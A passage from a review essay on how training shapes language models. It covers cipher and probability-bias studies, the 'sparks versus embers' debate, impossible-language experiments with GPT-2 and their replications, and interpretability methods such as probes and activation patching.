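Shuffled sentences differ from ordinary ones in grammar as well as probability, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of probability. A smaller experiment avoided this problem by changing only one word. For example, the correct answer to one cipher was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote that they "were changed for security reasons". On such items, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. This is the most persuasive evidence in the paper because both sentences are grammatical and nearly identical.

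The paper claims that rare cases are harder for the models, and explicitly not that they are impossible. The researchers asked for answers directly, without letting the models work step by step. They would have had to try every reasonable way of helping a model to show that it cannot do a task, but they only had to treat two cases alike to show that one is harder, because a demand that affects both equally cannot explain the difference. The weaker claim also remains true after later improvements. If a model with better prompting scores 90 per cent on common sentences and 60 per cent on rare ones, the rare ones are still harder.

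McCoy's team did not give the same tasks to people, who also find improbable sentences harder to process. The team suspects that people are less sensitive to probability in tasks like these, but acknowledges that only a fair comparison could establish this.

### Working letter by letter

Writing out each step should, in principle, keep a model from relying on its prior, since it has little chance to guess a familiar word from a single letter. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with seven-letter words encoded using each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. GPT-4 solved almost none of them at most shifts when it had to answer at once. It averaged 32 per cent when it decoded one letter per line and then wrote the whole word. It was nearly perfect when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers and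 kept the logic the same, so its trouble with letters did not come from an inability to subtract.

The researchers worked out what different methods would look like in the scores. A system that follows the rule exactly should always be right. One that makes occasional slips should do worse as each letter takes more steps. One that remembers particular ciphers should do best at 13, the commonest shift, and one that leans on its prior should do better with common words. GPT-4's accuracy showed all of the last three patterns. It fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered towards 25. The recovery makes sense because moving back 25 letters is the same as moving forward one, so a shift of n takes at most

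min(n, 26 − n)

steps in the shorter direction. GPT-4 seems to have used both directions and sometimes confused them.

The study also recorded whether the separate letters were right and whether the final word was right. Adding up its counts for 100 words of each kind shows the prior's effect.

| | Every letter right in the working | Final word right |
|---|---|---|
| Shift of 4, common words | 26 | 53 |
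| Shift of 4, nonsense words | 21 | 8 |
| Shift of 13, common words | 16 | 70 |
| Shift of 13, nonsense words | 16 | 26 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4's working was fully correct equally often for common and nonsense words, but its final answers were right 70 times for common words and 26 times for nonsense words. It gave right answers despite faulty working when those answers were familiar words, and wrong answers despite correct working when the right answer looked like a mistake. Writing out the working still helped. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no working. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model was reasoning, but noisily, and that its memory and its prior both influenced the reasoning.

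If the prior overrides information the model already has, weakening the prior should improve the answers. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, using a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. In one case, the model decoded a word letter by letter, got the right letters for "infidel", and then wrote "infield". Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the request raised its accuracy from 11.5 to 49.2 per cent in counting and from 12.8 to 46.3 per cent in forming acronyms, but only from 31.9 to 34.5 per cent in ciphers. The added instruction contained no new information about the tasks, so the model must already have been able to solve many of the items it had been getting wrong.

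Brief extra training on one layer raised accuracy much further, to at least 99 per cent on ciphers and acronyms, even for answers that never appeared in that training. This result is weaker evidence about what the model already knew, because training on thousands of problems can also teach a skill. The researchers point out that the same training helped less with multiplication, where the prior should not matter, but multiplying three-digit numbers may be harder to learn.

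### Models trained to reason

OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in preview in September 2024, was a harder test for the theory because its training had also rewarded it for solving problems. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave it some of the original tasks. It did much better than the earlier models on most of them, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable sentences to 92 per cent for the most probable.

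The effect of task frequency had almost disappeared in o1. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 per cent accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9 per cent. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", it did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. With improbable sentences, it did worse on the rare rot-12 cipher than on rot-13. Task frequency also affected the length of o1's hidden reasoning on the easier tasks. It used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although it was almost equally accurate on both.

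There is less evidence from later models. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tests a method in which models write better instructions for a task, using shift ciphers among other tests. The method helped most with the less common shifts. It also improved the results of two reasoning models from around early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at its lowest effort setting, so they still made mistakes on such problems.

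In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a prior directly. They gave strings of random letters to small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 and asked which shift had produced each string. Random letters contain no evidence for any shift, so a consistent preference must come from the model. They averaged each model's log-odds for each shift over many strings and found clear preferences in every model.

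Those preferences differed between models, which a simple version of the theory does not easily explain. If they reflected how often each shift occurs on the internet, models trained on broadly similar text should have similar preferences. A model might also favour a number for reasons unrelated to ciphers. Cheng and colleagues treat the prior as a summary of behaviour and do not assume that the models carry out Bayesian inference. None of these experiments measured how the probability of the answer affects the leading models of 2026.

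### Probabilities that do not add up

A prior could also distort a model's judgement of how likely an event is. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. They then combined the answers in sums that should come to zero. In people, sums with as many terms added as subtracted come out near zero, and lopsided ones do not. A lopsided example is

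P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The language models' answers followed the same pattern, although the larger models deviated less.

Zhu and Griffiths explain this with a theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler. It assumes that a judge draws N samples from memory and mixes them with a prior centred on one half. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the prior, the average judgement is

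(N/(N + 2β)) × θ + β/(N + 2β).

With N = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities of A, of B without A, and of either event are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which are coherent. The judge will report 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the sum is 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10 instead of zero. Each judgement includes an extra 0.1, and one of these extras remains because two terms are added and only one is subtracted. The extras cancel when a sum adds as many terms as it subtracts.

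Zhu and Griffiths suggest that predicting text led the models to judge in this way, and cite work that treats learning from examples in a prompt as implicit Bayesian inference. But a rival theory, in which random noise distorts each judgement, fits the data equally well. People also show the pattern without a language model's training, so it is weak evidence that this training causes the pattern in models.

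Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a different rule. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a news source is careful, and that a report is true with probability 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Then the probability that the report is true should be

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Potash asked for each figure in a separate conversation so that a model could not adjust one answer to fit another. On average, GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the calculated ones by 1.5 percentage points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which remained when he reworded the questions. Haiku's and DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than those calculated from their own figures, while Gemini's tended to be lower. Longer reasoning was not associated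 with greater coherence.

The comparison covered only 90 questions and used a rule that Zhu and Griffiths did not, so it cannot show whether the old pattern has disappeared. But some current models judge probabilities almost coherently, at least on problems like these. Gemini and Haiku make opposite errors, which are hard to explain by a shared training objective.

### Can any result refute the theory?

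McCoy and his co-authors focused on next-word prediction because it made up most of the training of the models they studied. This reason weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning, but rational analysis can take the new goal into account. A system rewarded for correct answers should improve on problems that a computer can check, including rare ones. It should keep more of the behaviour it learned from next-word prediction on tasks where such rewards are rare. The results from o1 fit this pattern, and the team concluded that a full analysis must consider every kind of training a system has had.

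That conclusion is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test. The reward for reasoning could have explained equal performance by o1 on common and rare cases, and next-word prediction could explain the difference that was actually found. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin raised a similar problem in biology in 1979, when they criticised colleagues who treated every trait as an adaptation and replaced each failed adaptive explanation with another. McCoy's team cites their criticism and does not expect a model's goals to explain everything about the model.

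In one passage, the original paper goes further and counts any setting with the predicted difference as support for the theory, even if other settings show no difference. By that standard, almost no result could count against the theory. The paper also suggested that models needed to run code to do well on its tasks. That expectation was wrong, because within months o1 did several of them almost perfectly through written reasoning.

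Individual predictions can still fail. When o1's scores were too high to show an effect of task frequency, the researchers made the tasks harder. The effect then appeared, as the theory predicted, but it might not have, so this was a real test. In a stricter test, researchers would compare a single model before and after reinforcement learning, and state in advance how much the gap in accuracy between common and rare answers should shrink on each kind of problem. The prediction would be false for that model if the gap vanished while the model was still making many mistakes, or if rare answers became easier than common ones.

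Even a successful prediction may not show that next-word prediction caused the behaviour. McCoy and his colleagues grant that any system that models text would probably favour common sentences, and that any system that learns from examples would probably favour common tasks. Their results are therefore better evidence for lasting effects of learning from text than for lasting effects of predicting the next word. To separate the two, researchers would need to train networks on the same text with different training tasks.

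### "Sparks versus embers"

Bubeck and McCoy debated each other in Berkeley in December 2024, in the Simons Institute's *Debate* (2024). The motion was that "current LLM scaling methodology is sufficient to generate new proof techniques", specifically those "needed to resolve major open mathematical conjectures such as p!=np". That conjecture holds that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Bubeck, who had moved to OpenAI, spoke for the motion, and McCoy, of Yale, spoke against it.

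Bubeck's case for optimism rests largely on the pace of progress. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) describes another debate three months later, in which he said that in a couple of years models had gone from high-school mathematics to working on problems that no human can solve alone. He also said that benchmarks do not show understanding, and that people have to judge it by probing how deep a system can go.

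McCoy's research gives a reason to doubt that scaling is enough. A new proof technique is rare by definition, and GPT-4 was as sensitive to rarity as the smaller GPT-3.5, even though it performed better overall. But McCoy also insists that "harder" does not imply "impossible", so opponents of the motion must also argue that the difficulty will not shrink enough. The two sides would also have to agree on whether "current scaling" in 2024 included the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o1. If it did not, a later success by a reasoning model would not settle the motion.

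By January 2026, people outside the AI companies could point to new mathematical results from AI. Slashdot's *AI Models Are Starting To Crack High-Level Math Problems* reports on an online archive of more than 1,000 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fifteen had moved from "open" to "solved" since Christmas, and AI was credited in 11 of the solutions. The mathematician Terence Tao counted eight problems on which AI had made meaningful progress by itself, and six more on which it had helped by finding and extending earlier research. He considered AI well suited to the archive's many obscure problems, which are often straightforward.

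Nobody had published these solutions before, so the results refute any reading of "Embers" as saying that language models can only repeat familiar text. They don't refute the comparative claim. To test that, someone would have to check whether, among problems equally hard for mathematicians, models solve more of those that yield to common techniques. The results also don't settle the Simons motion, which was about new techniques and major conjectures.

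When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, its president, Greg Brockman, said top scientists were telling the company that the models produced useful new ideas. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) quotes this claim and predicts that experts will struggle to agree on what counts as an AI discovery. A speaker at an OpenAI event in March 2026 suggested that models' success with Erdős problems had come from solving many of the easier ones quickly. This account is more modest than Brockman's claim and closer to Tao's assessment.

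When a company announces a proof, software such as Lean can check a formal version of it line by line. This can establish that the proof is valid, but not that its technique is new or that people contributed little to it. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* describes a test in which several mathematicians each took a lemma, a smaller result used in a larger proof, from a paper they had not yet put online and gave it to language models to prove. Because the papers were not online, the models could not have memorised the proofs. However, the mathematicians had already decided which lemmas their proofs needed, and working this out for a major conjecture is a large part of what a model would have to do to satisfy the Simons motion.

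## Training models from scratch as an experiment

Tests on a finished model can vary the questions but not its training. For example, GPT-4 decoded the rot-13 cipher far better than rot-12, which McCoy and colleagues attributed to rot-13 being much more common on the internet. But rot-13 is also the only shift that undoes itself when applied twice, which could explain the difference instead. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to retrain GPT-4 on data in which rot-12 was more common.

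Researchers who train their own networks can test how a change in the training text affects behavior. They prepare two versions of a text that differ in one respect, train networks of the same design on each for the same number of steps, and give both the same test. Any difference in behavior then comes from the change in the text or from chance, because the weights start from random values and the text arrives in random order. Careful researchers therefore train several networks on each version and check that the difference between versions is larger than the differences among networks trained on the same version. A study may need dozens of networks, so researchers usually train small ones. Many use GPT-2 small, which has a little over 100 million weights and takes hours to train.

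Researchers can also keep the text and change the training task, which helps separate the effects of learning from text from those of predicting the next word. To turn "The dog that will chase the cat will bark" into a question, English speakers move the second "will" to the front: "Will the dog that will chase the cat bark?" A learner that had noticed only word order might move the first "will" and produce "Will the dog that chase the cat will bark?" In 2018 McCoy and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but trained networks to predict the text, and these networks learned the English rule. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) attributes the difference to the new training task. *How cognitive science can contribute to AI* describes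 how Stephanie Chan used controlled training data to find out why models can learn from examples in their input.

### What linguists disagree about

The English rule for questions depends on how words group into phrases. It moves the main clause's "will" to the front, however many words come before it. Children reliably learn such rules without explicit correction and without making the errors that rival rules would produce. As Millière and Buckner explain, Noam Chomsky and many other linguists conclude that the speech children hear fits too many possible grammars, so children must be born with constraints specific to language. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, and they call the proposed constraints Universal Grammar.

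If people have such constraints, some imaginable languages should be impossible for any child to acquire in the normal way. Linguists' usual example is a language whose rules count words, such as one that makes a verb plural by putting a marker four words after it. In a 2023 article in the *New York Times*, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull claimed that language models "learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". In their view, a system that can learn any language cannot explain why human languages are the way they are. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chomsky's comparison of such models to a theory of physics that consists of the words "Anything goes".

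Steven Piantadosi took the opposite view the same year in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*. He argued that the models learn grammar without the built-in constraints Chomsky thought necessary, and that they are better theories of language than those of Chomsky's school. Roni Katzir replied in *Why large language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition* that the models don't learn important parts of what speakers know. He and Danny Fox added in 2024 that the models do not separate competence from performance, or what is correct from what is likely. Comparing matched pairs of sentences partly avoids this problem, but it doesn't show that the model itself makes the distinction.

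Futrell and Mahowald hold a middle position. They think linguistic theory still gives the best account of what speakers know, and that models cannot replace it. But they think models show how a system very unlike the one linguists had assumed can learn grammatical structure, which suggests hypotheses about the brain. They argue that a system trained on strings of words isn't necessarily limited to representing strings of words, since people learn language from sounds and aren't limited to patterns of sound. Their critics Jonathan Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz wrote that this "centrism is an illusion".

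Researchers can train a network on an impossible language without ethical objections, but they can't settle the matter by raising children on one. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, call that idea "deeply unethical" and point out that the alternatives are weak. Adults can learn small invented languages in a laboratory, but only under very limited conditions, and the languages they already speak affect the results. Existing languages are an imperfect guide because migration and contact influenced which features spread.

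### Twelve impossible versions of English

In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested Chomsky's claim directly. They wrote programs to turn BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words meant to resemble what an English-speaking child might encounter, into 12 impossible languages and three control versions that kept English word order. Most of the programs rearranged the pieces that GPT-2 splits text into, rather than whole words. For example, GPT-2 splits "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf".

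| Change to English | What "They clean his very messy bookshelf." becomes |
|---|---|
| Shuffle each group of three pieces in the same way | his They clean books very messy . he lf |
| Put every other piece first, then the rest | They his messy he . clean very books lf |
| Shuffle in an order fixed by the sentence's length | They messy . lf his very books clean he |
| Reverse everything after a randomly placed marker, R | They clean his R . lf he books messy very |
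| Put the plural marker, P, four words after the verb | They clean his very messy bookshelf P . |

Another language shuffled every sentence at random. The control for the counting languages used the same markers but put them directly after the verb, as in "They clean P his very messy bookshelf".

The team trained five GPT-2 small networks on each language and tested them at intervals on 10,000 new sentences in the same language. They measured learning by perplexity. For a sentence of n tokens it is

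exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)),

and lower is better. A network with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens each time.

Perplexity was lowest for ordinary English throughout training and highest for the random shuffle, followed by the shuffles that depend on sentence length. Shuffling within small groups raised perplexity less than shuffling within large ones. The reversed languages were much closer to their control, and the counting languages differed only slightly from theirs.

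The team tested the counting languages more closely because these matter most to linguists. They measured each network's surprisal at the marker, which is −log₂ of the probability the network gave the marker at that point. The control networks had the lowest surprisal throughout training. They also showed the largest difference in surprisal between the correct marker and the word that would follow if the marker were missing. The other networks also learned to predict markers in the right places, but less well, and they did better at counting tokens than words.

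Kallini and colleagues suspect that the networks learn English more easily because its words are usually close to the words that help predict them. Training on next-token prediction favours such patterns, and people may favour them too because they process speech as it arrives. If so, general limits on processing could explain part of what linguists attribute to Universal Grammar.

### Were these the right languages?

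Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, reply that the difficult languages were simply random or more complex than English. They have an interest in the outcome because their 2020 study was the only experiment Chomsky and his co-authors cited. That study found that an older type of network learned subject-verb agreement well even in partly reversed sentences.

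They are clearly right about the random shuffle. Suppose a sentence has ten different tokens. Shuffling makes all 10! = 3,628,800 orders equally likely, so a predictor that somehow knew which tokens the sentence contained would still need

log₂(10!) ≈ 21.8 bits

to specify their order, or about 2.2 bits per token. Ordinary English needs far fewer, because most of those orders would never occur. No learner of any kind could avoid this cost, so the random shuffle says nothing about what GPT-2 in particular finds natural.

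This argument does not apply to the other shuffles, which are reversible. They contain exactly as much information as English, so a perfect predictor would do equally well on both, and the extra perplexity must come from the network. However, Bowers and Mitchell observe that a shuffle that depends on length gives every sentence length a different random word order. A network that reads from left to right has no information about the length when it starts, and almost any learner would find such a language hard. They add that every learning method must do badly on some kinds of data, so it is not surprising that GPT-2 learns some languages slowly. They think the important result is that GPT-2 learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English.

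The two sides are partly testing different claims. The 2023 article said that models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily, and Kallini's results contradict that for GPT-2. They don't show that GPT-2 has difficulty with languages for the same reasons people do. The study's best evidence for shared reasons comes from the counting languages, but the linguist Tim Hunter found a flaw in them.

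In the control the marker stands next to the verb, while in the counting language it stands four words away. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that the two languages therefore differ in distance as well as in counting. Linguists claim that human languages often relate distant words through phrase structure and never by counting, not just that counting is harder than putting two things side by side. A fairer comparison would separate the marker from the verb in both languages. In one, the marker S for a singular verb would come after the verb's object, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee". In the other, it would come four words after the verb, as in "He clean the bookshelf with glee S". Hunter admits that a program would have trouble finding the end of the object in every sentence of a large collection.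 He also notes that people can learn a simple counting rule as a puzzle, so the test should be whether a learner finds counting harder than phrase structure, rather than whether it can learn to count at all. By that standard, GPT-2's success with counting is weaker evidence against it than Bowers and Mitchell suppose.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, object to the scale from possible to impossible languages. They argue that nobody has a firm theory of which languages are impossible, so there is no basis for calling one impossible language more impossible than another. Kallini and colleagues agree that there is no accepted definition of an impossible language, and they invite their critics to propose better examples, which anyone could then test by the same method.

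The evidence from people is also limited. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (Chemla and Nefdt, 2024) describes an early study in which researchers taught Berber and an invented language, Epun, to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. He had trouble with the impossible rules in Epun, but he was one unusual adult who already knew many languages. In a later brain-imaging study, people learned rules based on phrase structure and rules based on word order, and different brain regions responded to the two kinds. Neither study shows how a child would handle impossible rules.

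### Replications that disagree

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 small in 12 languages from four families. They trained the networks on translations of the same sentences, which came to about 10 million words in English. On English they got the same ranking of impossible languages as Kallini's team. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version at every stage they measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring tokens gave a slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some other differences faded late in training.

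But when the researchers compared all the languages on one scale, perplexity did not cleanly separate the real ones from the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexities than English shuffled in groups of three. Arabic is plainly no less possible for people than lightly scrambled English, so perplexity alone cannot distinguish possible languages from impossible ones.

Another of their experiments shows why. They rearranged only the noun phrases, so that "the three fantastically interesting books" might become "books three the fantastically interesting", an order that no known language uses. All five fixed orders they tried, including the usual English order, had lower perplexity than the natural text. Natural English has exceptions, such as "a beautiful five days", so imposing one order everywhere makes the text more predictable, and perplexity partly measured that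 regularity. When the networks instead chose between the natural and rearranged versions of a sentence, they favoured the natural text over the two orders that no language uses.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a much more negative result. They trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six impossible versions of each, and compared the average perplexity over the course of training. The real language had lower perplexity in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.89). Swapping neighbouring tokens raised perplexity in eight of the nine languages. Reversing whole sentences failed to raise it in seven of the nine, as did exchanging just the first and third tokens.

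Ziv and colleagues list several differences from the earlier work, including the amount of text and how they adjusted the learning rate. They also treated whole words as tokens, whereas Kallini's and Yang's networks used pieces of words. Ziv's team doesn't expect this to affect comparisons within a language, but it might. Kallini's programs could split "bookshelf" into "books", "he" and "lf" and then shuffle the pieces, even though they predict one another almost perfectly. Shuffling whole words keeps those pieces together, so some of the difficulty Kallini's team measured may have come from broken words rather than unnatural grammar. Broken words would not explain the counting results, and nobody has yet isolated their effect.

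The negative result also has weaknesses. Ziv and colleagues report about one hour of computing per experiment and about 81 hours in total, which is consistent with training only one network on each of their 81 datasets. Kallini's team trained five per language and Yang's trained three. Counting how often the real language wins also gives tiny and large differences the same weight, and many of the pairs were nearly identical. Still, Ziv and colleagues argue reasonably that if GPT-2 shared a deep human preference, ordinary changes in the training settings should not remove it.

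Two smaller studies also gave mixed results. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that on one dataset, GPT-2 small's final loss was more than twice as high on reversed text as on natural text, a far larger gap than Kallini's team found for reversal. The study trained only one network per condition. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), which followed Kallini's protocol to test a special way of preparing a network before training, reports that the impossible language was easier in some comparisons.

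### Do larger models behave differently?

In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models with up to 14 billion weights. They measured how much higher perplexity was on the impossible language than on its control.

| Change to English | GPT-2 | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
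| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Partial reversal | 10% | 7% | 3% |

Jia and colleagues took Llama and Qwen models that had already trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and trained them further on altered English. The gaps for counting and reversal became very small, and the researchers conclude that larger models come to rely on meaning instead of grammar and so master impossible languages, as Chomsky's side had claimed. But a model that knows English well can learn to decode a scrambled version of it, as a person can learn to read mirror writing. The result is evidence of how well a trained model adapts, not of whether a large network trained from scratch would learn the impossible languages as easily.

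The models in the table also differ in more than size. A Qwen model with half a billion weights had smaller gaps on all four changes than a Llama model with 3 billion. Qwen had also trained on twice as much text, and the two families split text into tokens differently.

### Removing a rare construction

Scrambling every sentence changes many things at once, and a smaller change can give a result that is easier to interpret. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald, 2024) uses a smaller change to study phrases like "a beautiful five days". The word "a" normally goes with a singular noun, yet speakers accept this phrase and reject "a five beautiful days". The construction is rare, and a model that handles it might have memorised examples or might have generalised from other parts of English. Nobody can tell which from a finished model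 trained on much of the internet.

Misra and Mahowald trained small transformers on BabyLM text, and others on a copy without the sentences containing constructions like "a beautiful five days". They then tested whether each network gave a proper example a higher probability than faulty versions with the words in the wrong order or one word missing. The networks trained without the construction did worse than the others, but still scored above chance. In other copies, the researchers replaced the construction with a scrambled form such as "a five beautiful days". Networks learned these scrambled forms less well than the real construction.

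The researchers then looked for the source of this knowledge. English has more common phrases in which "a" comes before a plural noun, such as "a few days". Networks trained on text without related phrases like these did worse on the rare construction. Among networks that did see the construction, those that saw it with a greater variety of words generalised better. The experiment identifies part of the evidence the networks used, which no test of a finished model could do. This conclusion assumes that the program removed nearly all the sentences it was meant to, and it concerns a single construction.

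This result bears on the poverty of the stimulus because it shows that a learner can learn a rule partly from indirect evidence. Counting only the examples of "a beautiful five days" in a child's input would underestimate how much evidence the input contains about the construction. The result does not show that children use the same indirect evidence, and a defender of Universal Grammar could reply that this construction was never among those that children supposedly cannot learn from what they hear.

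### From small networks to children

Millière and Buckner point out that most models are trained on far more text than any child hears, so their success with grammar doesn't directly answer the argument about children. Training on small collections of text removes much of this difference. Yang and colleagues equate 10 million words with what children hear in their first two to five years. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) states that networks trained on child-sized collections can do well on grammar tests, but that the usual tests don't cover the biases children rely on when they learn words.

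The amount of language a child receives is only one part of the child's experience. BabyLM includes transcribed speech to children, but also books, film subtitles and simplified Wikipedia articles. The network receives this as written tokens, so it never has to find word boundaries in a stream of sound. It cannot see what people are talking about, ask for anything or be misunderstood. Training may also repeat the same text many times. Ziv's networks processed 3,000 batches of 512 sequences, each up to 1,024 tokens long. If every sequence was full, that is about 1.6 billion tokens from a collection of 90 million, or roughly 17 passes. Some of these differences favour the child, who gets help from gestures, objects and other people.

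Successes in these experiments are easier to interpret than failures. If a network with no built-in grammar learns a rule from text that is no more informative than a child's experience, the rule can be learned without constraints specific to language. If the network fails, the cause may be its design, its size or a lack of visual input.

The significance of even a successful result depends on how little was built into the network. Chemla and Nefdt dispute the common assumption that language models start without relevant biases. Training adjusts a network's weights, but engineers have already chosen its design, and over the years they kept the designs that worked well on human language. Chemla and Nefdt compare this to natural selection. A GPT-2 network with random weights hasn't been trained on any text, but its design already reflects this selection. If it then learns English more easily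 than scrambled English, that bias could come partly from the selection of its design, much as Chomsky thinks a child's bias comes partly from evolution.

Kallini and Potts accept that a network's preferences alone are not evidence about people. Researchers have to propose how some property of the network corresponds to a property of the human mind, and then test the proposal. Their example is memory. Current models can look back at thousands of earlier words with effectively perfect recall, and people cannot. If languages keep related words close together because human memory is limited, then networks with weaker recall should separate possible from impossible languages more sharply than GPT-2 does. Researchers could test this by training both kinds of network on the same pairs of languages, including the pairs Hunter proposed.

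## Looking inside the network

When Misra and Mahowald removed a rare construction from their training text, they learned which evidence their networks had relied on, but not what the trained networks did with a phrase like "a beautiful five days". Researchers study what a network does with an input by reading its internal activity, changing it, or tracing how one part affects another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such attempts from the 1980s onwards. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can learn to spread a concept across many units, and in 1991 Jeffrey Elman followed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. Most of this work is now called mechanistic interpretability.

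### What a probe can read

A language model computes a new vector at each layer for every token it reads. A researcher can test whether those vectors contain information about grammar by collecting thousands of them, labeling each with the word's part of speech, and training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on new sentences, the vectors contain the information in a form that the probe can extract. Barez and colleagues date the height of this work to 2016–2019, when researchers looked for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length.

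A probe also learns, so it may deserve some of the credit for a high score. It could recognise the vector for "walk" and memorise that "walk" is usually a verb, even if the network had done nothing to work out the word's role in the sentence. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compared probes to craftspeople rather than thermometers. Their remedy was to give every word in the vocabulary a random label, keep that label wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network cannot have learned these labels, so they attribute any success to the probe's own ability to memorise. They then compute

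selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose two probes identify the part of speech correctly 97 per cent of the time, but one scores 70 per cent on the random labels and the other scores 93. Their selectivities are 27 and 4 points, so the second probe's high score is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

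Random labels are an imperfect control. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that such a task mostly rewards memorisation and doesn't resemble natural language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by prompting the language model scored 74 per cent on the random labels, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, though another test in the same paper suggested the opposite.

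Newer studies design the control around the specific shortcut a probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied internal states from a model's written reasoning into another run and trained probes to predict which states would lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

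Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. The network may not use that information, just as smoke from a chimney shows whether a factory is running but isn't used to make anything.

### Changing the activity

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing its internal activity and observing how the output changes. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and, separately, on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The researcher then copies the activity at "Colosseum" in one layer into the same place in the Eiffel Tower run and lets the model continue. If the output is now "Rome", the copied activity was enough to change it.

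The usual measure of success is how far the output moved. Let D be the logarithm of the probability of "Rome" minus the logarithm of the probability of "Paris". The effect of the copy is

(D after copying − D before) / (D in the Colosseum run − D before).

Suppose D is −4 in the Eiffel Tower run, 4 in the Colosseum run and 2 after the copy. The copy has raised D by 6 out of a difference of 8, so the effect is 75 per cent. The other 25 per cent must depend on activity the researcher did not copy.

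Researchers can also erase activity to see whether the model needs it, as in the experiment that removed information about singular and plural. But this can understate what a component normally contributes, because other components may compensate for its loss. Attention heads, for example, are small units that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Kevin Wang and colleagues switched off certain heads in GPT-2 small, other heads that had done little until then took over part of the work. Large changes can instead overstate a component's importance, because they can push the network into a state that no real text would produce. Its output may then change for reasons that have little to do with the researcher's hypothesis.

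### Circuits and learned features

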